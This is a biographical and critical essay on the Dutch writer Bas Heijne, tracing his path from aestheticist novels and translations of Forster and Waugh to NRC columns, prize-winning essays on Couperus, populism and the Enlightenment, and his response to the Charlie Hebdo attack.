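# Bas Heijne: Dutch essayist, novelist and NRC columnist

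## Education, novels and translations, 1978 to 1994

Bas Heijne, born in 1960, is a Dutch essayist and columnist who began as a novelist and translator. He writes for NRC, a Dutch national daily newspaper formerly called NRC Handelsblad. Maarten Dessing reported in *Les billets d'humeur de Bas Heijne* (Les plats pays, 2017) that on Saturdays everyone who wanted a say in Dutch public debate would ask the others whether they had read Heijne's short weekly analysis of politics and society yet. His first books show little sign of this later work. The young Heijne thought that literature should stay well away from the news, and both of his novels are about men who expect life to turn into a book.

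Heijne grew up in Zwanenburg, a village between Haarlem and Amsterdam. He studied English at the University of Amsterdam from 1978 to 1984, according to Steenhuis's *Bas Heijne*, a May 1994 entry in a critical lexicon of modern Dutch-language literature. He also found his literary models through his studies. DBNL's *Bas Heijne*, his author page at the digital library of Dutch literature, lists three articles on the English novelist E.M. Forster from 1983 and 1984, and a translation of Forster's essay "Art for Art's Sake". The phrase stands for the doctrine that art needs no moral or social purpose. Oscar Wilde, one of its most ardent defenders, was among Heijne's heroes in those years, according to Les plats pays.

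### *Laatste woorden*

Heijne published his first novel, *Laatste woorden* ("Last Words"), in 1983, when he was twenty-three and still a student. Most of the reviews date from 1984, but DBNL and *Heijne, Bas*, a short biographical entry by Steenhuis and Van Bork (2006), both date the first edition to 1983.

The hero is a thirty-five-year-old Amsterdam author, Immanuel "Jojo" ter Braak. While his boyfriend Vincent, a star of popular song, is on holiday in Italy, Jojo tries to start a new novel but gets nowhere. De Rover's *Griezelige mannen en artiesten* ("Creepy Men and Artistes"), a 1984 review in the weekly Vrij Nederland, gives the most detailed account of what follows. Vincent is killed on the back of a scooter belonging to Alessandro, a young Italian, when it goes into a ravine. Jojo travels to the funeral in Florence with his upstairs neighbour, a widow who worshipped Vincent and who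 eventually adopts Alessandro. Nearly all the characters then meet in Amsterdam at a party for a volume of poems, the only copy of which is kept under a glass dome. The guest of honour, a singer called Ruth Rhodes, is drunk on whiskey, trips over her gown and smashes the dome. Jojo follows her to Rome, where things end badly for both of them. In the end he concludes that he is no writer and decides never to write again.

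Dessing's article in Les plats pays calls this hero Menno ter Braak, the name of a real Dutch novelist (1902–1940) who made his name in the 1930s as an essayist, largely through the press. Menno is almost certainly a slip, since De Rover, who quotes the novel at length, and Steenhuis both give the first name as Immanuel. The surname is enough for the allusion, which now looks rather prophetic given Heijne's later career as an essayist and columnist.

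Heijne wrote the book like a film, mostly in dialogue, with short sentences, short paragraphs and a lot of repetition. An all-knowing narrator tells the story, but late in the book he becomes an "I" who comments on the book itself. The host of the party, the poet and aesthete Otto de Germain, is a version of Wilde, though De Rover also saw the Dutch writer Gerrit Komrij in him. Heijne told the interviewer Joost Niemöller that he leaned on the English satirist Evelyn Waugh for style and technique. Wilde and Forster, too, interested him for their style, above all their dialogue.

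Much of the satire is about literary talk. Jojo plans an article arguing that Western civilisation has fallen apart, so that modern artists can no longer form a coherent picture of the world. He will call such artists "Fragmentists", a new name that seems enough to put the chaos in order, and he expects his fellow critics to take up the word soon.

De Rover turned this joke on Heijne, ending his review with the hope that this book and another first novel he discussed with it would be their authors' last words for the time being. He argued that novels about the inability to write a novel had been around since the Symbolists, and that the paradox can produce irony of a high order, but only if the story has some flavour of its own, which he thought Heijne's lacked. *Een debutant met ‘laatste woorden’ (Bas Heijne)*, a 1985 notice in the journal Ons Erfdeel, raised much the same concern but judged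 the book favourably. It compared the book with two recent Dutch novels about writers who fail to write, by Nicolaas Matsier and Leon de Winter, and found that such books tend to keep the dryness of an essay. Heijne, it said, had proved that this could be avoided. Newspaper critics were also divided. Steenhuis lists headlines that run, in translation, from "Strong debut" to "A hasty debut". Even the hostile critics mostly granted that Heijne had talent.

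### Translations and travels

Heijne's publisher announced a second novel, *Suez*, straight after the first, but it took nine years. In the meantime he translated, travelled and wrote for newspapers and weeklies.

Heijne's translations closely follow his taste. According to Steenhuis, he began with Forster's *Monteriano* (the Dutch title of *Where Angels Fear to Tread*) in 1984, for which he also wrote an afterword, followed by *A Room with a View* in 1987 and a volume of Forster's stories in 1988. He then translated Waugh's novels *Scoop* (1988), *A Handful of Dust* (1989) and *The Loved One* (1993). He also translated stories by Tennessee Williams. Steenhuis's list stops in May 1994 and does not include Joseph Conrad, the novelist most important to Heijne's later view of man.

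Heijne also follows Forster's routes in the travel stories of *Vreemde reis* ("Strange Journey", 1987). In the title story he meets the American novelist Edmund White, who was HIV-positive and who talks with him at length about AIDS. Two years later Heijne (1989) wrote in a column that television had shown everybody what the world looks like and that the tourist had overtaken the traveller. With little left to describe, travel stories were becoming less about travel and more about the story. His own book fits this description well, since he travels partly to follow or meet other writers.

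### The ivory tower

Heijne developed his view of art in his columns for Vrij Nederland's book supplement from 1988, and Steenhuis pieced it together from them. Heijne disliked novels that give the reader an easy shock of recognition, and he considered emphatically realistic novels documentary journalism rather than literature. He held that literature is ambiguous by definition and that prose has to suggest things, so nobody can use it to educate people. He didn't think this made literature amoral. He thought writers should develop a moral vision and weave it into the story without stating it.

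According to Les plats pays, Heijne believed in 1983 that literature could have only itself as its subject. By the end of the decade his view was milder. In the column "Kakofonie" ("Cacophony") he complained that reporters had turned into chroniclers and novelists into reporters of street noise. A novelist may look at the world and listen to the din, he wrote, "but from an ivory tower" (translated).

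The heroes of Heijne's fiction are nearly always gay, and he takes this for granted in the fiction. He did not call himself a gay writer and had no hope of changing the world with novels: "Then you'd do better to hand out condoms on the Dam" (translated; the Dam is Amsterdam's central square). Heijne (1989) explained his reasoning in a column about England. A reviewer in The Observer had praised Stephen Spender's novel *The Temple* for treating homosexuality as a part of normal life. Heijne argued that anyone who feels the need to say that shows that he finds it unusual himself. His other example was John Mortimer's novel *Summer's Lease*, in which an Englishman answers an Italian count's disgust at Wilde with a list of great homosexual artists. Heijne found this little lesson ridiculous. He blamed Clause 28, the measure that forbade British local authorities to "promote" homosexuality, for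 turning homosexuality back into an issue that people must either defend or attack.

Heijne's criticism is sharp, though it was easier to find the matter amusing in Amsterdam than in London. If the law really did narrow everybody's consciousness, as Heijne said, an English novelist could hardly ignore it when writing, and such a time may produce a clumsy defence.

In a lecture on the decline of reading, the critic Jaap Goedegebuure blamed a media "bombardment" of information and asked who would dare to admit to leaving a bought book unread. Heijne (1989) answered "Me" (translated). He thought the problem was instead that Dutch readers had become one large reading club, in which people read what everyone else was reading so that they had something to talk about. He compared a reader who leaves the club to a walker who loses his companions in a dark wood. The walker has to get over feeling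 abandoned before he can see what is around him, and he will never be able to share all of it afterwards.

### *Suez*

Heijne put these ideas into practice most fully in *Suez*, which finally came out in 1992. The novel takes place around 1900 on a ship bound for the Dutch East Indies. Its narrator is Cornelis Zeylmaker, an ageing, hypochondriac poet who was once famous as the "poet of happiness" and has lost his illusions. "Love, that was my favourite word" (translated), he says of his collected verse. He hopes to begin a new life in the East.

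Zeylmaker watches the other passengers and makes up stories about them. He has imagined or interpreted nearly everything on the page, including what the passengers say. The love affairs on board copy the love in poems, his own included. When he loses control of the passengers, he feels betrayed: "They left me to my fate, just when I was vulnerable" (translated). Beneath his inventions is a confession that he suppressed his homosexuality throughout his marriage and felt liberated when his wife died. His guilt about that relief is at the centre of the book. Heijne leaves the reader to work out what happens on the ship and what happens only in the poet's head. The setting is also an in-between one, a canal that joins East and West at the turn of a century.

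Steenhuis saw Gustav von Aschenbach, the writer in Thomas Mann's *Death in Venice*, as a model for Zeylmaker. Both have given up their lives for art and are fixated on the classical ideal of the beautiful boy. The boredom, the atmosphere on board and the sense of approaching doom reminded Steenhuis of Louis Couperus and Marcellus Emants, two Dutch novelists of the late nineteenth century. Steenhuis also found many elements of Forster's *A Passage to India*.

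Emants may be the closest of these. A 1989 column in Vrij Nederland, probably Heijne's own "Bekentenis" ("Confession"), discussed Termeer, who narrates Emants's novel *A Posthumous Confession* and has murdered his wife. Termeer sets out to confess but ends up justifying himself, because his arguments do not match his motives. The column presented this as typical of all autobiography, in which the writer also builds a monument to himself. Zeylmaker has not killed anyone, but his wife is dead and he feels guilty, and his account of himself deserves the same suspicion.

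Critics were hard on the book's prose. Heijne had kept the short, stammering sentences of his debut and added long stretches of inner monologue, often full of pathos. Tom van Deel, in the newspaper Trouw, thought the language made the novel almost impossible to read. He rejected the comparison with Emants in the title of his review, "No posthumous confession" (translated). Arnold Heumakers, in de Volkskrant, called the prose cardboard. These were serious complaints about a writer who ranked style above subject. Other critics were kinder. Hans Warren, in a Zeeland paper, used his headline to praise an elegant game with the reader. The book went into a second printing.

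Both novels are stories of initiation. In Steenhuis's reading, the heroes are sure that all life ends in a book, and then they encounter a life that doesn't. Van Bork likewise describes aesthetes whose ideals clash with hard reality. Jojo and Zeylmaker hold something like Heijne's early views and both suffer for it, so the fiction was never quite consistent with his doctrine.

### From fiction to the newspaper

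Critics received Heijne's columns far better than his novels. He collected the columns in *Heilige monsters* ("Sacred Monsters", 1989), which the critic Hugo Brems found learned, intelligent and full of common sense. Cyrille Offermans called him the best new columnist of recent years.

One vocal exception was Bart de Man, who attacked the collection in the Flemish magazine De Brakke Hond in June 1990. According to Cossee (1990), in *Tijdschrift*, De Man thought Heijne's opinions were sound but too tamely put, and that polemic should use every rhetorical weapon. Cossee suspected that De Man's pride was hurt, because Heijne had called him rash in one of the columns. But there was also a real disagreement about polemic. A column in Vrij Nederland (1989) had mocked critics who recognise polemic only when it sounds like W.F. Hermans, a novelist famous for demolishing his enemies in print, and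 had argued that this led to pastiche.

Heijne himself did not think much of the form. Heijne (1989) called a column at best a "poor man's essay", and warned that columnists could make Dutch literature of the late twentieth century look like preachers' literature, as that of the nineteenth did. (Steenhuis reports the warning as one about moralising novels, but in the column itself the target is columnists.)

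Most of the pieces were about books and the talk surrounding them, but some covered other subjects. In one, Heijne (1989) complained of an age of forecasts and statistics, in which every hour of sunshine and every road death became an entry in a series. In another, Heijne (1990) noted that four young artists in a group interview had spoken of politics as a painful ailment, like haemorrhoids. They had discussed only how politics affects art, never how art affects politics, so a strict believer in keeping art apart from the world would have had no reason to object.

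Frans Kellendonk (1951–1990), a novelist, had much to do with this change. He was Heijne's friend and a great example to him. Kellendonk's novel *Mystiek lichaam* ("Mystical Body") appeared in May 1986 and had sold 40,000 copies by the time Goedegebuure wrote the lexicon entry *Mystiek lichaam. Een geschiedenis*. It deals with homosexuality and AIDS, which are also subjects in Heijne's work. Heijne once cautiously called it the most intimate novel in Dutch literature since the war. He also saw it as a topical novel of ideas that took up current questions without the engagement of newspaper headlines. This let him relax his own doctrine, so that he could still reject the novel as a pamphlet in disguise but accept that a novel might address its time. By 1994, according to Steenhuis, literary engagement had begun to appeal to him.

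He tried this himself in writing about AIDS. He thought the disease mattered beyond the epidemic because it had changed how both homosexuals and heterosexuals saw themselves. In 1993 he published two stories about it in anthologies, "Cherry" and "Slecht ding" ("Bad Thing"), without naming the disease in either.

Heijne became a regular contributor to NRC Handelsblad in 1991, a year before *Suez*. After the story collection *Vlees en bloed* ("Flesh and Blood") in 1994, he gave up fiction almost completely, apart from rewriting *Laatste woorden* in 1995. Dessing argues in Les plats pays that Heijne, like other writers of his generation, discovered that society mattered after all, and that the free and cheerful world of his youth, in which people seemed to live in natural harmony with their surroundings, had been a fiction. A simpler reason may also have played a part. For years, critics had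 praised his columns and travel stories but complained about the prose of his novels. In 1994 he also returned to one of his old models, Couperus, with *De mystiek der zichtbare dingen* ("The Mysticism of Visible Things"), an essay on the novel *De stille kracht*. It opens with the remark that most people think they have already read the novel.

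## How he writes columns and essays, and the prizes they won

The attacks of 11 September 2001 and the murder of Pim Fortuyn on 6 May 2002 turned Heijne from a literary critic into a weekly commentator on society. Fortuyn, a politician, had won a large following within months by campaigning against immigration, Islam and the political establishment. An environmental activist shot him nine days before a general election. Dessing writes in Les plats pays that the Dutch had until then argued in public about speed limits in built-up areas and food safety. Afterwards they argued about who they were, how inclusive their society should be and where they stood in Europe, and Heijne joined in with a beginner's passion.

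The change was less sudden than this suggests. Heijne had been at NRC for ten years, and AIDS and Kellendonk's novel had already drawn him away from the idea that art should keep out of current affairs. But by his own account, which Heynders (2013) reports in *Individual and Collective Identity*, a study of his essays, he took little interest in politics before he became a columnist. Writing the column made him ask where he stood as an individual in society.

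*Hollandse toestanden* ("Dutch Conditions") collects his NRC pieces from December 2002 to 2004. They deal with the unrest after 11 September, Fortuyn's death and the murder of the film-maker Theo van Gogh by an Islamist on 2 November 2004. The book won the Henriëtte Roland Holst Prize in 2005. The jury complained that many writers seemed condemned to voice a personal opinion, and unanimously found that Heijne alone rose above this. It thought he could use big words without making them hollow and had as much empathy as judgement.

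The jury also linked his skill at this to his generation, which seemed to have been born too late for both the war and the rebellion of the sixties. He grew up when nobody was forced to take a position, it argued, and was at his best now that people were. Dessing similarly calls Heijne lucky to have been in his prime when the news mattered more than ever. This explanation is plausible, but plenty of Dutch writers his age lived through the same years without becoming essayists of this kind.

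### From an observation to a book

Most of Heijne's essays grow out of his columns. In a 2012 interview with Vrij Nederland, he said he collected his "loot" in the turmoil of current affairs and dragged it to his "lair" (both translated), where he made something that went deeper than the news. He compared the column to a performance for an audience he knows is there but cannot see.

Heynders, a literary scholar at Tilburg University, studied how Heijne structures his longer pieces. Her main example is *Moeten wij van elkaar houden?* ("Should We Love Each Other?", 2011), his book-length essay on Dutch populism. She found that he opens a chapter with something he has seen or lived through, moves on to a general political issue and ends by discussing a book. His tone shifts from personal story to rational argument as the chapter proceeds.

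Heijne begins the chapter "Identity is a Mystery" with a trip he made to Bosnia at the end of 2010, some fifteen years after the war between the country's Muslims, Serbs and Croats. He found that the liberal young people there had pinned their hopes on the European Union. He then turns to identity in general and brings in *The Tenth Parallel* (2010), in which the American journalist Eliza Griswold describes her travels through the parts of Africa and Asia where Christianity and Islam meet. Like Griswold, he observes that people who lack a strong national identity tend to embrace religion, which attracts them precisely because it is ultimately incomprehensible.

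Heijne relies heavily on Griswold's book, but only as a comparison, since Bosnia is thousands of kilometres north of the tenth parallel. The young Bosnians looked to Europe, while many of the people in her book looked to God, and a reader can see both as ways of making up for a weak nation. The idea is interesting, but one trip and one book can't establish it. Poland is an obvious counterexample, since national feeling and Catholicism have long strengthened each other there.

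In a later chapter, Heijne borrows the historian Zeev Sternhell's account of a tradition opposed to the Enlightenment, but unlike Sternhell he refuses to treat that tradition only as a danger. Heynders considers this typical of Heijne, who she says thinks by taking up other writers' ideas and rethinking them. The three steps may not fit every chapter, however. In her summary, the chapter on the internet and celebrity culture has neither a personal scene nor a book at its centre.

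The book as a whole also begins and ends with Heijne's own life. It opens with his family's trips to the seaside and the videos his father made of them. It closes with lunches at a neighbour's house, where his friend's father read aloud from the Bible and the young Heijne realised that he would never belong to the community of believers, though he has never lost the longing to belong to one. Heynders traces this way of writing back to Montaigne, the sixteenth-century inventor of the essay, who put himself into his texts and distrusted final judgements. Heijne follows him in ending with a childhood memory rather than saying what the Dutch should do about populism.

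In the article in which he called the column a poor man's essay, Heijne (1989) was especially scornful of the personal column, a "bastard genre" (translated) that he described as a view of the world from behind the kitchen sink. Somewhat ironically, his own method also starts from personal experience. But he uses it to get to a subject and then leaves the experience behind, which is probably the difference the 2005 jury had in mind.

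### A traditional public intellectual

Heynders calls Heijne a traditional public intellectual. She defines a public intellectual as someone who reflects on critical concepts and comments on society from a distance, but who is also engaged and goes against the prevailing culture. These demands conflict, because the writer's authority depends on staying apart from politics and the media, while reaching the public requires entering both and simplifying ideas.

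Heynders considers Heijne traditional because his authority comes from his achievement in literature. She relies on the British historian Stefan Collini, who describes intellectuals as people with a recognised achievement in one field who have earned a reputation for addressing non-specialists. She contrasts Heijne with the celebrity intellectual, who knows that an emotional one-liner on television can do more than a long argument.

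Heynders's article is partly an answer to Frits Bolkestein, a former leader of the Dutch conservative liberals. In a 2011 book, Bolkestein argued that intellectuals are good with abstract ideas but have no practical experience of politics, so they are easily drawn to fascism and communism. Heynders replies that their distance from politics is what lets them criticise it. She has a point, but this doesn't really answer Bolkestein's charge, since a person can be distant enough to criticise politics and still be wrong about what would work. Heijne's caution is a better defence, because a writer who prefers doubt to certainty is not easily converted to any doctrine.

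Heynders's description of Heijne as "traditional" becomes less exact when she brings in Antonio Gramsci, the Italian communist who distinguished traditional intellectuals, such as priests and teachers, from "organic" ones, who express the ideas of the class they belong to. Heijne often mentions his middle-class background in Zwanenburg to show that he understands ordinary people who are drawn to populism, so Heynders finds something organic in him as well. By the end of the article she describes the two roles as "intimately intertwined", which may well be true of Heijne.

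Heynders mainly read two essays, both from 2011. Her close reading can show how Heijne builds an argument and what sort of person he appears to be on the page, but not how readers respond. She attributes his position in Dutch public life to his "trustworthy, deliberative and convincing discourse", but she did not study whether the public trusts him or finds him convincing. We also can't learn much about his weekly column from two essays he had time to rework, since the column has far less room for a trip, an issue and a book.

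Heijne has also given public lectures. In 2003 he gave the Kellendonk Lecture, named after his late friend, under the title *De werkelijkheid* ("Reality"). In an interview beforehand he said that the writers he loved had a moral bent: "They want to understand something of the world and of man" (translated). Although he had refused to call himself a gay writer, in 2005 he gave the Mosse Lecture, an annual lecture in Amsterdam paid for by a fund that the historian George Mosse endowed to support gay and lesbian studies.

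In 2008 he hosted *Zomergasten* ("Summer Guests"), a programme by the public broadcaster VPRO in which one guest spends an evening discussing film and television clips they have chosen. The format suits an essayist because the conversation repeatedly moves from a clip to a larger subject. He later presented the VPRO series *De volmaakte mens* ("The Perfect Human"), on human enhancement. By 2013 he had more than 15,000 followers on Twitter and followed 37 accounts. According to Heynders, he used it mostly to announce his own work, though he also had discussions with his followers.

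### *Echt zien*

In his literary essays, Heijne asks what novels are still good for if the news is so absorbing, a question his own career had raised. *Echt zien* ("To Really See", 2011) opens with a conversation he had with the English novelist Tim Parks. After a period of physical trouble, Parks had lost his taste for fiction and come to think that people can live full and happy lives without ever opening a novel. Heijne recognised the feeling. He had to overcome a reluctance to begin a novel, which at times felt close to aversion. Fiction could seem a weak extract of the reality he felt pressed to interpret. The novelists he still thought worth reading were mostly dead, among them Conrad, Dostoevsky, Henry James and Couperus.

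He blames this partly on the media. He argues that a daily flood of images has made our idea of reality unstable and fleeting. People have lost much of their sense of history, and they treat culture as an extension of their own personality when it should confront them with something strange. In his view, critics have made things worse, because university specialists can no longer explain to ordinary readers why literature matters. Novelists, too, no longer have much influence on public life.

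Heijne still sees a purpose for the novel. He writes that human imagination keeps drawing a veil over reality and that literature tears it away, "paradoxically through fiction" (translated). In his view, a good novel takes myths apart, makes clichés unusable and disturbs easy ideas of good and evil. He draws on the critic Gabriel Josipovici, who holds that modernist writers know reality won't fit into a story but still feel the need to impose some order on life by telling one. Heijne also quotes Conrad, who said that his task was "before all, to make you see".

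Both the veil and the thing that tears it are made of imagination, so Heijne needs a way to distinguish stories that show us reality from stories that hide it better. Pointing to Conrad and Dostoevsky doesn't supply one, and a populist politician also promises to tear the veil from things. Still, the position is consistent with his earlier views. In the 1980s he disliked novels that gave readers an easy shock of recognition, and in 2011 he still wanted literature to be different from life, but had added the reason that the difference helps people see the world they live in.

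The sharpest criticism came from Van Kan, in *De aap et de apostel* ("The Ape and the Apostle"), a 2012 essay in the literary magazine Tirade. He grouped Heijne with Parks and the American writer David Shields, whose book *Reality Hunger* had appeared a few months earlier. All three had written novels and lost interest in them, and he suspected that they were projecting their own discontent onto the novel. He compared them to jaded travellers who have seen every mountain range and blame the Dolomites. He added that a reader whose marriage to the novel has failed after thirty years has no reason to think that everybody else finds it unattractive.

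Van Kan also thought the argument about distance and involvement was a false one. Kafka left the politics, newspapers and street lamps of Prague out of his fiction, yet few writers tell us more about being human. Any novel relates to reality somehow, and none consists of reality alone, so Van Kan thought critics should stop imposing their private demands on the form.

This criticism applies more to the opening of *Echt zien* than to its conclusion. Shields declared the novel dead, whereas Heijne ended up defending it on grounds that would include Kafka. Van Kan is more persuasive about Heijne himself. He argued that someone who always wants to be close to the front line will make an excellent essayist but will lack the distance that fiction requires. He recalled that Kellendonk, who died before Heijne began his weekly columns about society, had heard that Heijne was working on a novel and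 asked, "Isn't he far too worldly for that?" (translated).

### *Angst en schoonheid*

Heijne makes his best case for literature in *Angst en schoonheid* ("Fear and Beauty", 2013), an essay of about 140 pages on Couperus (1863–1923). He had been reading Couperus for almost thirty years and calls him his imaginary friend. The book's subtitle repeats the title of Heijne's 1994 essay on *De stille kracht* ("The Hidden Force"), Couperus's novel about colonial officials in the Dutch East Indies.

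Heijne thinks all of Couperus's work is about how we can give meaning to an existence that has none. In *Couperus als imaginary friend*, a warm appreciation of Heijne's book, Kemperink agrees that this question is central. As a young writer, Couperus kept looking for an answer in philosophical systems, but his doubts always returned, and he eventually accepted that there was no answer. Heijne considers him brave for this, which few people had said before, and is scathing about admirers who care only for the dandy in a pink carnival costume.

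The "mysticism of visible things" in the subtitle is the idea that great forces are hidden behind small, everyday objects and events. Heijne illustrates it with a story about a bathroom in the Indies. Couperus was about to take a bath one evening when he saw a servant in a white turban leave through a second door, which he found was locked from the inside. He concluded that he had seen a ghost, bathed quickly, shivering with fear, and later turned the experience into the most famous scene of *De stille kracht*. Heijne calls the bathroom the dark heart of the novel.

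He also takes a side in a dispute about Orlando, the Italian friend who often appears in Couperus's newspaper sketches. Couperus's biographer Frédéric Bastet believed that Orlando existed. Heijne thinks that at least the close friendship was made up. He argues that Couperus needed it to look real, because only then could fiction enter his life deeply enough to transform it. Kemperink finds this convincing and notes that Couperus certainly invented the country house where he set one of the scenes with Orlando. But Couperus could have invented the house and still based Orlando on a real friend, and Heijne's argument explains why Couperus might have made him up without showing that he did.

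Kemperink disagrees with Heijne on one point. Heijne suggests that Couperus deliberately overspent so that he would have to keep writing, because writing kept him sane. After reading Couperus's letters to his publisher, Kemperink suspects that he was simply bad with money.

Heijne says he reads Couperus "personally", and Kemperink had rarely seen the word "I" so often in a book about a writer. This approach risks turning Couperus into Heijne, but she thinks he avoids that by saying what in Couperus he dislikes or does not share. He calls the symbolist works and the novels about kings unreadable, and he does not find the lasting consolation that Couperus found in classical statues and ruins. He knows only the sudden "fright of beauty" (translated), as Couperus called it, at something like a flight of dragonflies. Still, the Couperus who remains, a doubter who cannot give himself to a single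 conviction, looks to me a good deal like Heijne.

The jury that gave the book the J. Greshoff Prize, a biennial award for essays, saw this resemblance as a strength. According to its report, *J. Greshoff-prijs 2014* (2014), the book crosses all the usual genre boundaries. It is a biography, an analysis of the novels, a portrait of a reader and an open attempt to win readers for Couperus. The jury called Heijne a bold and not very comfortable writer, who has no answer to the question of meaning either but can describe the lack of one in a consoling way.

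### The P.C. Hooft Award and the limits of the column

When the book club ECI founded an essay prize worth 100,000 guilders a year, Heijne (1988) wrote that everything about it, from the genre to the jury, was respectable, and that it would do nothing to stimulate essay writing. Nearly thirty years later he won the P.C. Hooft Award, one of the most prestigious literary prizes in the Netherlands. It honours a writer's work as a whole and rotates between fiction, essays and poetry. Earlier winners for essays, as listed in the Literatuurmuseum's *PC Hooft Prize 2023 awarded to Tijs Goldschmidt*, include Hugo Brandt Corstius, also a famous columnist, and Gerrit Komrij.

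The jury of the 2017 P. C. Hooft prize announced on 13 December 2016 that Heijne had won. *Bas Heijne wins the P. C. Hooft prize, 2017* (NU.nl, 2016) reports that the jury praised his engagement with a wide range of subjects, from hate vloggers to Wagner's *Ring* and from European referendums to the future of the novel. The jury also said that he writes as a thinker and thinks as a reader, which fits the way he builds his chapters around books. He received the award, worth 60,000 euros, in The Hague on 18 May 2017.

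Heijne still had doubts about columns when he won the prize. In 1989 he had argued against them mostly because they were fleeting by definition. Even then he often couldn't follow the stale feuds they alluded to, and he thought that in twenty years nobody would understand them without heavy annotation. He asked who would claim that Couperus's best newspaper pieces were better than his greatest novels. He blamed money and laziness for keeping the genre going. An essayist who worked on an argument for six months, he said, had five hundred readers and earned enough to feed his cat for a month, while a weekly columnist could afford champagne.

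Heijne came to think a little better of Couperus's newspaper pieces, and *Angst en schoonheid* counts many of them among the high points of Couperus's work. Even in 1989 he had said that they were often closer to stories than to columns. His opinion of columns in general hardly changed. In 2016, after some fifteen years of deadlines and fixed lengths, he took a six-month break. When he won the Hooft Award, he said that columns were at best the humus in which larger works grow, and Dessing wondered in *Les plats pays* how much longer he would want to keep writing them.

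The remark is kinder than "poor man's essay", because it treats columns as the soil that essays need. It also describes fairly well how he had come to work, using his columns as material for essays that then became books.

After the break, Heijne kept writing for NRC, at greater length. On 22 May 2019, the day before the Dutch voted in the European elections, the paper ran his essay *Europa is springlevend. Voor dat idee ga ik stemmen* ("Europe Is Alive and Well. That Is the Idea I'm Voting For"). It begins with a Socialist Party campaign video that portrayed the European commissioner Frans Timmermans as a power-hungry villain, set to Beethoven's "Ode to Joy". Heijne writes that the party presumably meant the music as mockery, but that it made him think. He then discusses 1985, when the European Community made the melody its official anthem, and the united Europe that this choice was supposed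 to promise.

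## Onbehagen and the argument about progress

Friedrich Schiller's words to the "Ode to Joy" promise that all people will become brothers. Heijne had been asking since 2011 whether people are capable of this, first in *Moeten wij van elkaar houden?* and then in a series of short books. He broadly shares what he calls the ideals of the Enlightenment, meaning reason, equality, tolerance and individual freedom as Western Europe understood them after the Second World War, but he has doubts about human beings. In a passage from the collection *Onredelijkheid* ("Unreasonableness") that Heynders quotes, he wrote that nobody disputes that the ideals are good and that "what matters is whether they are feasible."

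### Populism and the longing for community

When *Moeten wij van elkaar houden?* appeared, the Dutch minority government depended on the support of Geert Wilders, whose Party for Freedom campaigned against Islam. Heijne thought that Wilders's voters, like nearly everyone, wanted to belong to a community.

Populists accused a smug progressive elite of abandoning the ordinary man while it tried to build a better world. Heijne thought this was partly true, because progressives had preached anti-fascism and love between cultures but had lost touch with ordinary people. According to *Onmacht begrijpen zonder klakkeloos goed te praten*, Boeddhistisch Dagblad's summary of the essay, he also wrote that progressives recoiled from talk of identity and community. They therefore had no answer when populists took up both subjects, and they overlooked the harm that globalisation and immigration could do.

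Heijne criticised voters too. In online forums he found that people were nearly always angry at someone who refused to join in and hardly ever criticised themselves. He concluded that outspoken citizens crave a community but can't take part in one, so they blame somebody else. He saw powerlessness behind the anger, and he wanted to understand it without excusing it. On his trip to Bosnia he had also seen how strong group identity can be. Everywhere he met people who longed to escape from it and called their rulers' identity politics idiotic and dangerous, yet seemed unable to free themselves.

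Heijne drew on the Israeli historian Zeev Sternhell (1935–2020) to trace this conflict back to the eighteenth century. *Les anti-Lumières* (2006) describes two modernities that began in that century. One led through liberalism to democracy. The other, the Counter-Enlightenment, began with the politician Edmund Burke and the German philosopher Johann Gottfried Herder, who placed tradition and the nation above abstract reason. Burke believed that collective experience and God's will had shaped the existing order, so individuals had no right to overturn it in the name of human rights. Sternhell thought this tradition led directly to the horrors of the twentieth century.

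Heijne accepted that there were two modernities but called Sternhell's book as unbalanced as it was interesting. He complained that Sternhell dismissed all criticism of the Enlightenment as collaboration with the enemy. He thought both modernities answer human desires, so people swing between them, and any worldview that stresses one will eventually run into the other. The two also mix, as when populists defended Western freedoms as the property of their own culture, mostly to attack Islam, while opposing nearly everything else the Enlightenment stood for.

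Heijne describes a need and Sternhell a doctrine, so they are partly talking about different things. A person can long for community without believing that reason may never question the existing order, which is the doctrine Sternhell blamed for fascism. Heijne may therefore be right that the need is permanent, but this doesn't show that Sternhell was wrong about where the politics leads. A better objection to the direct line Sternhell draws from Burke to fascism is that Britain, Burke's own country, never became fascist.

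Sternhell also rejected the old charge that the Enlightenment thinkers were unworldly scholars, pointing out that many held public office. Heijne similarly conceded in a 2017 interview with Trouw that the philosophers did see how complicated people are. He said he was concerned with how his own time had received their legacy.

Heijne did not side with the populists in the end. He thought they wanted to get rid of all Enlightenment thinking, not only its politically correct excesses. He suggested that people may have gone wrong by treating the Enlightenment as a creed when it was an attitude to life, a laborious and uncertain attempt to control human impulses. In his view, we may not have to love or even like each other, but a true humanist knows that denying human nature is "as dangerous as wallowing in it" (translated).

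### From Zwanenburg to Paris

*Onbehagen* ("Unease"), published in September 2016, treats aggression as part of human nature, which in the 2011 essay had mostly meant the wish to belong. Heijne's revised and expanded thirteenth edition (2020) opens in a Paris bookshop on 7 January 2015. He was paying for *Soumission*, Michel Houellebecq's novel about an Islamic government in France, which had come out that day, when a friend texted him "Charlie Hebdo!" He thought at first that the satirical magazine had a funny new cover, but two gunmen had attacked its offices.

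Heijne was not far from the Charlie Hebdo attack and walked to the scene, without quite knowing why. About two hours after the attack, the boulevard was strangely quiet. Television reporters waited for their cameras to start, and further along people walked by with their shopping. Something terrible had happened, but it had no meaning yet. Over the following weeks people wrote millions of words to give it one, and "Je suis Charlie" went from a rallying cry to a cliché. Heijne kept remembering the hours before that, when he had faced something raw that none of his reasonable explanations fitted.

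The attack convinced Heijne that the view of man he had grown up with was out of date. His parents in Zwanenburg were children of the post-war reconstruction. Their lives kept getting a little better, and they believed their children would do better still. In this view, people would slowly outgrow their narrow group mentality. Racism would fade, nationalism would seem hopelessly dated, and religion would survive as a comforting ritual. Technology would deal with hunger and disease step by step. People took all this for granted rather than presenting it as a theory. They did add warnings, such as that everyone has a dark side, but these did little to weaken the optimism, and pessimism was thought to belong in the arts.

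Dostoevsky, Conrad and Couperus became Heijne's favourite novelists. In the early 1990s he translated Conrad's *Heart of Darkness*, which he calls a merciless reckoning with blind faith in civilisation. He writes that all three novelists had an instinct for people who can't live up to their own ideals and who hide an urge to destroy behind a stubborn belief in progress.

For years Heijne held both views and wondered whether a person could both believe in the Enlightenment and not believe in it. After 2001 he wrote about little else. This often bewildered progressives, who treated any interest in the emotions behind populism as intellectual treason. He recalls countless discussion evenings where people deplored the ugly feelings rising from below, which nobody in the room shared. Even so, he still saw his pessimism as a correction to the optimism of his youth. He writes that this was probably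 why something in him died that day in Paris.

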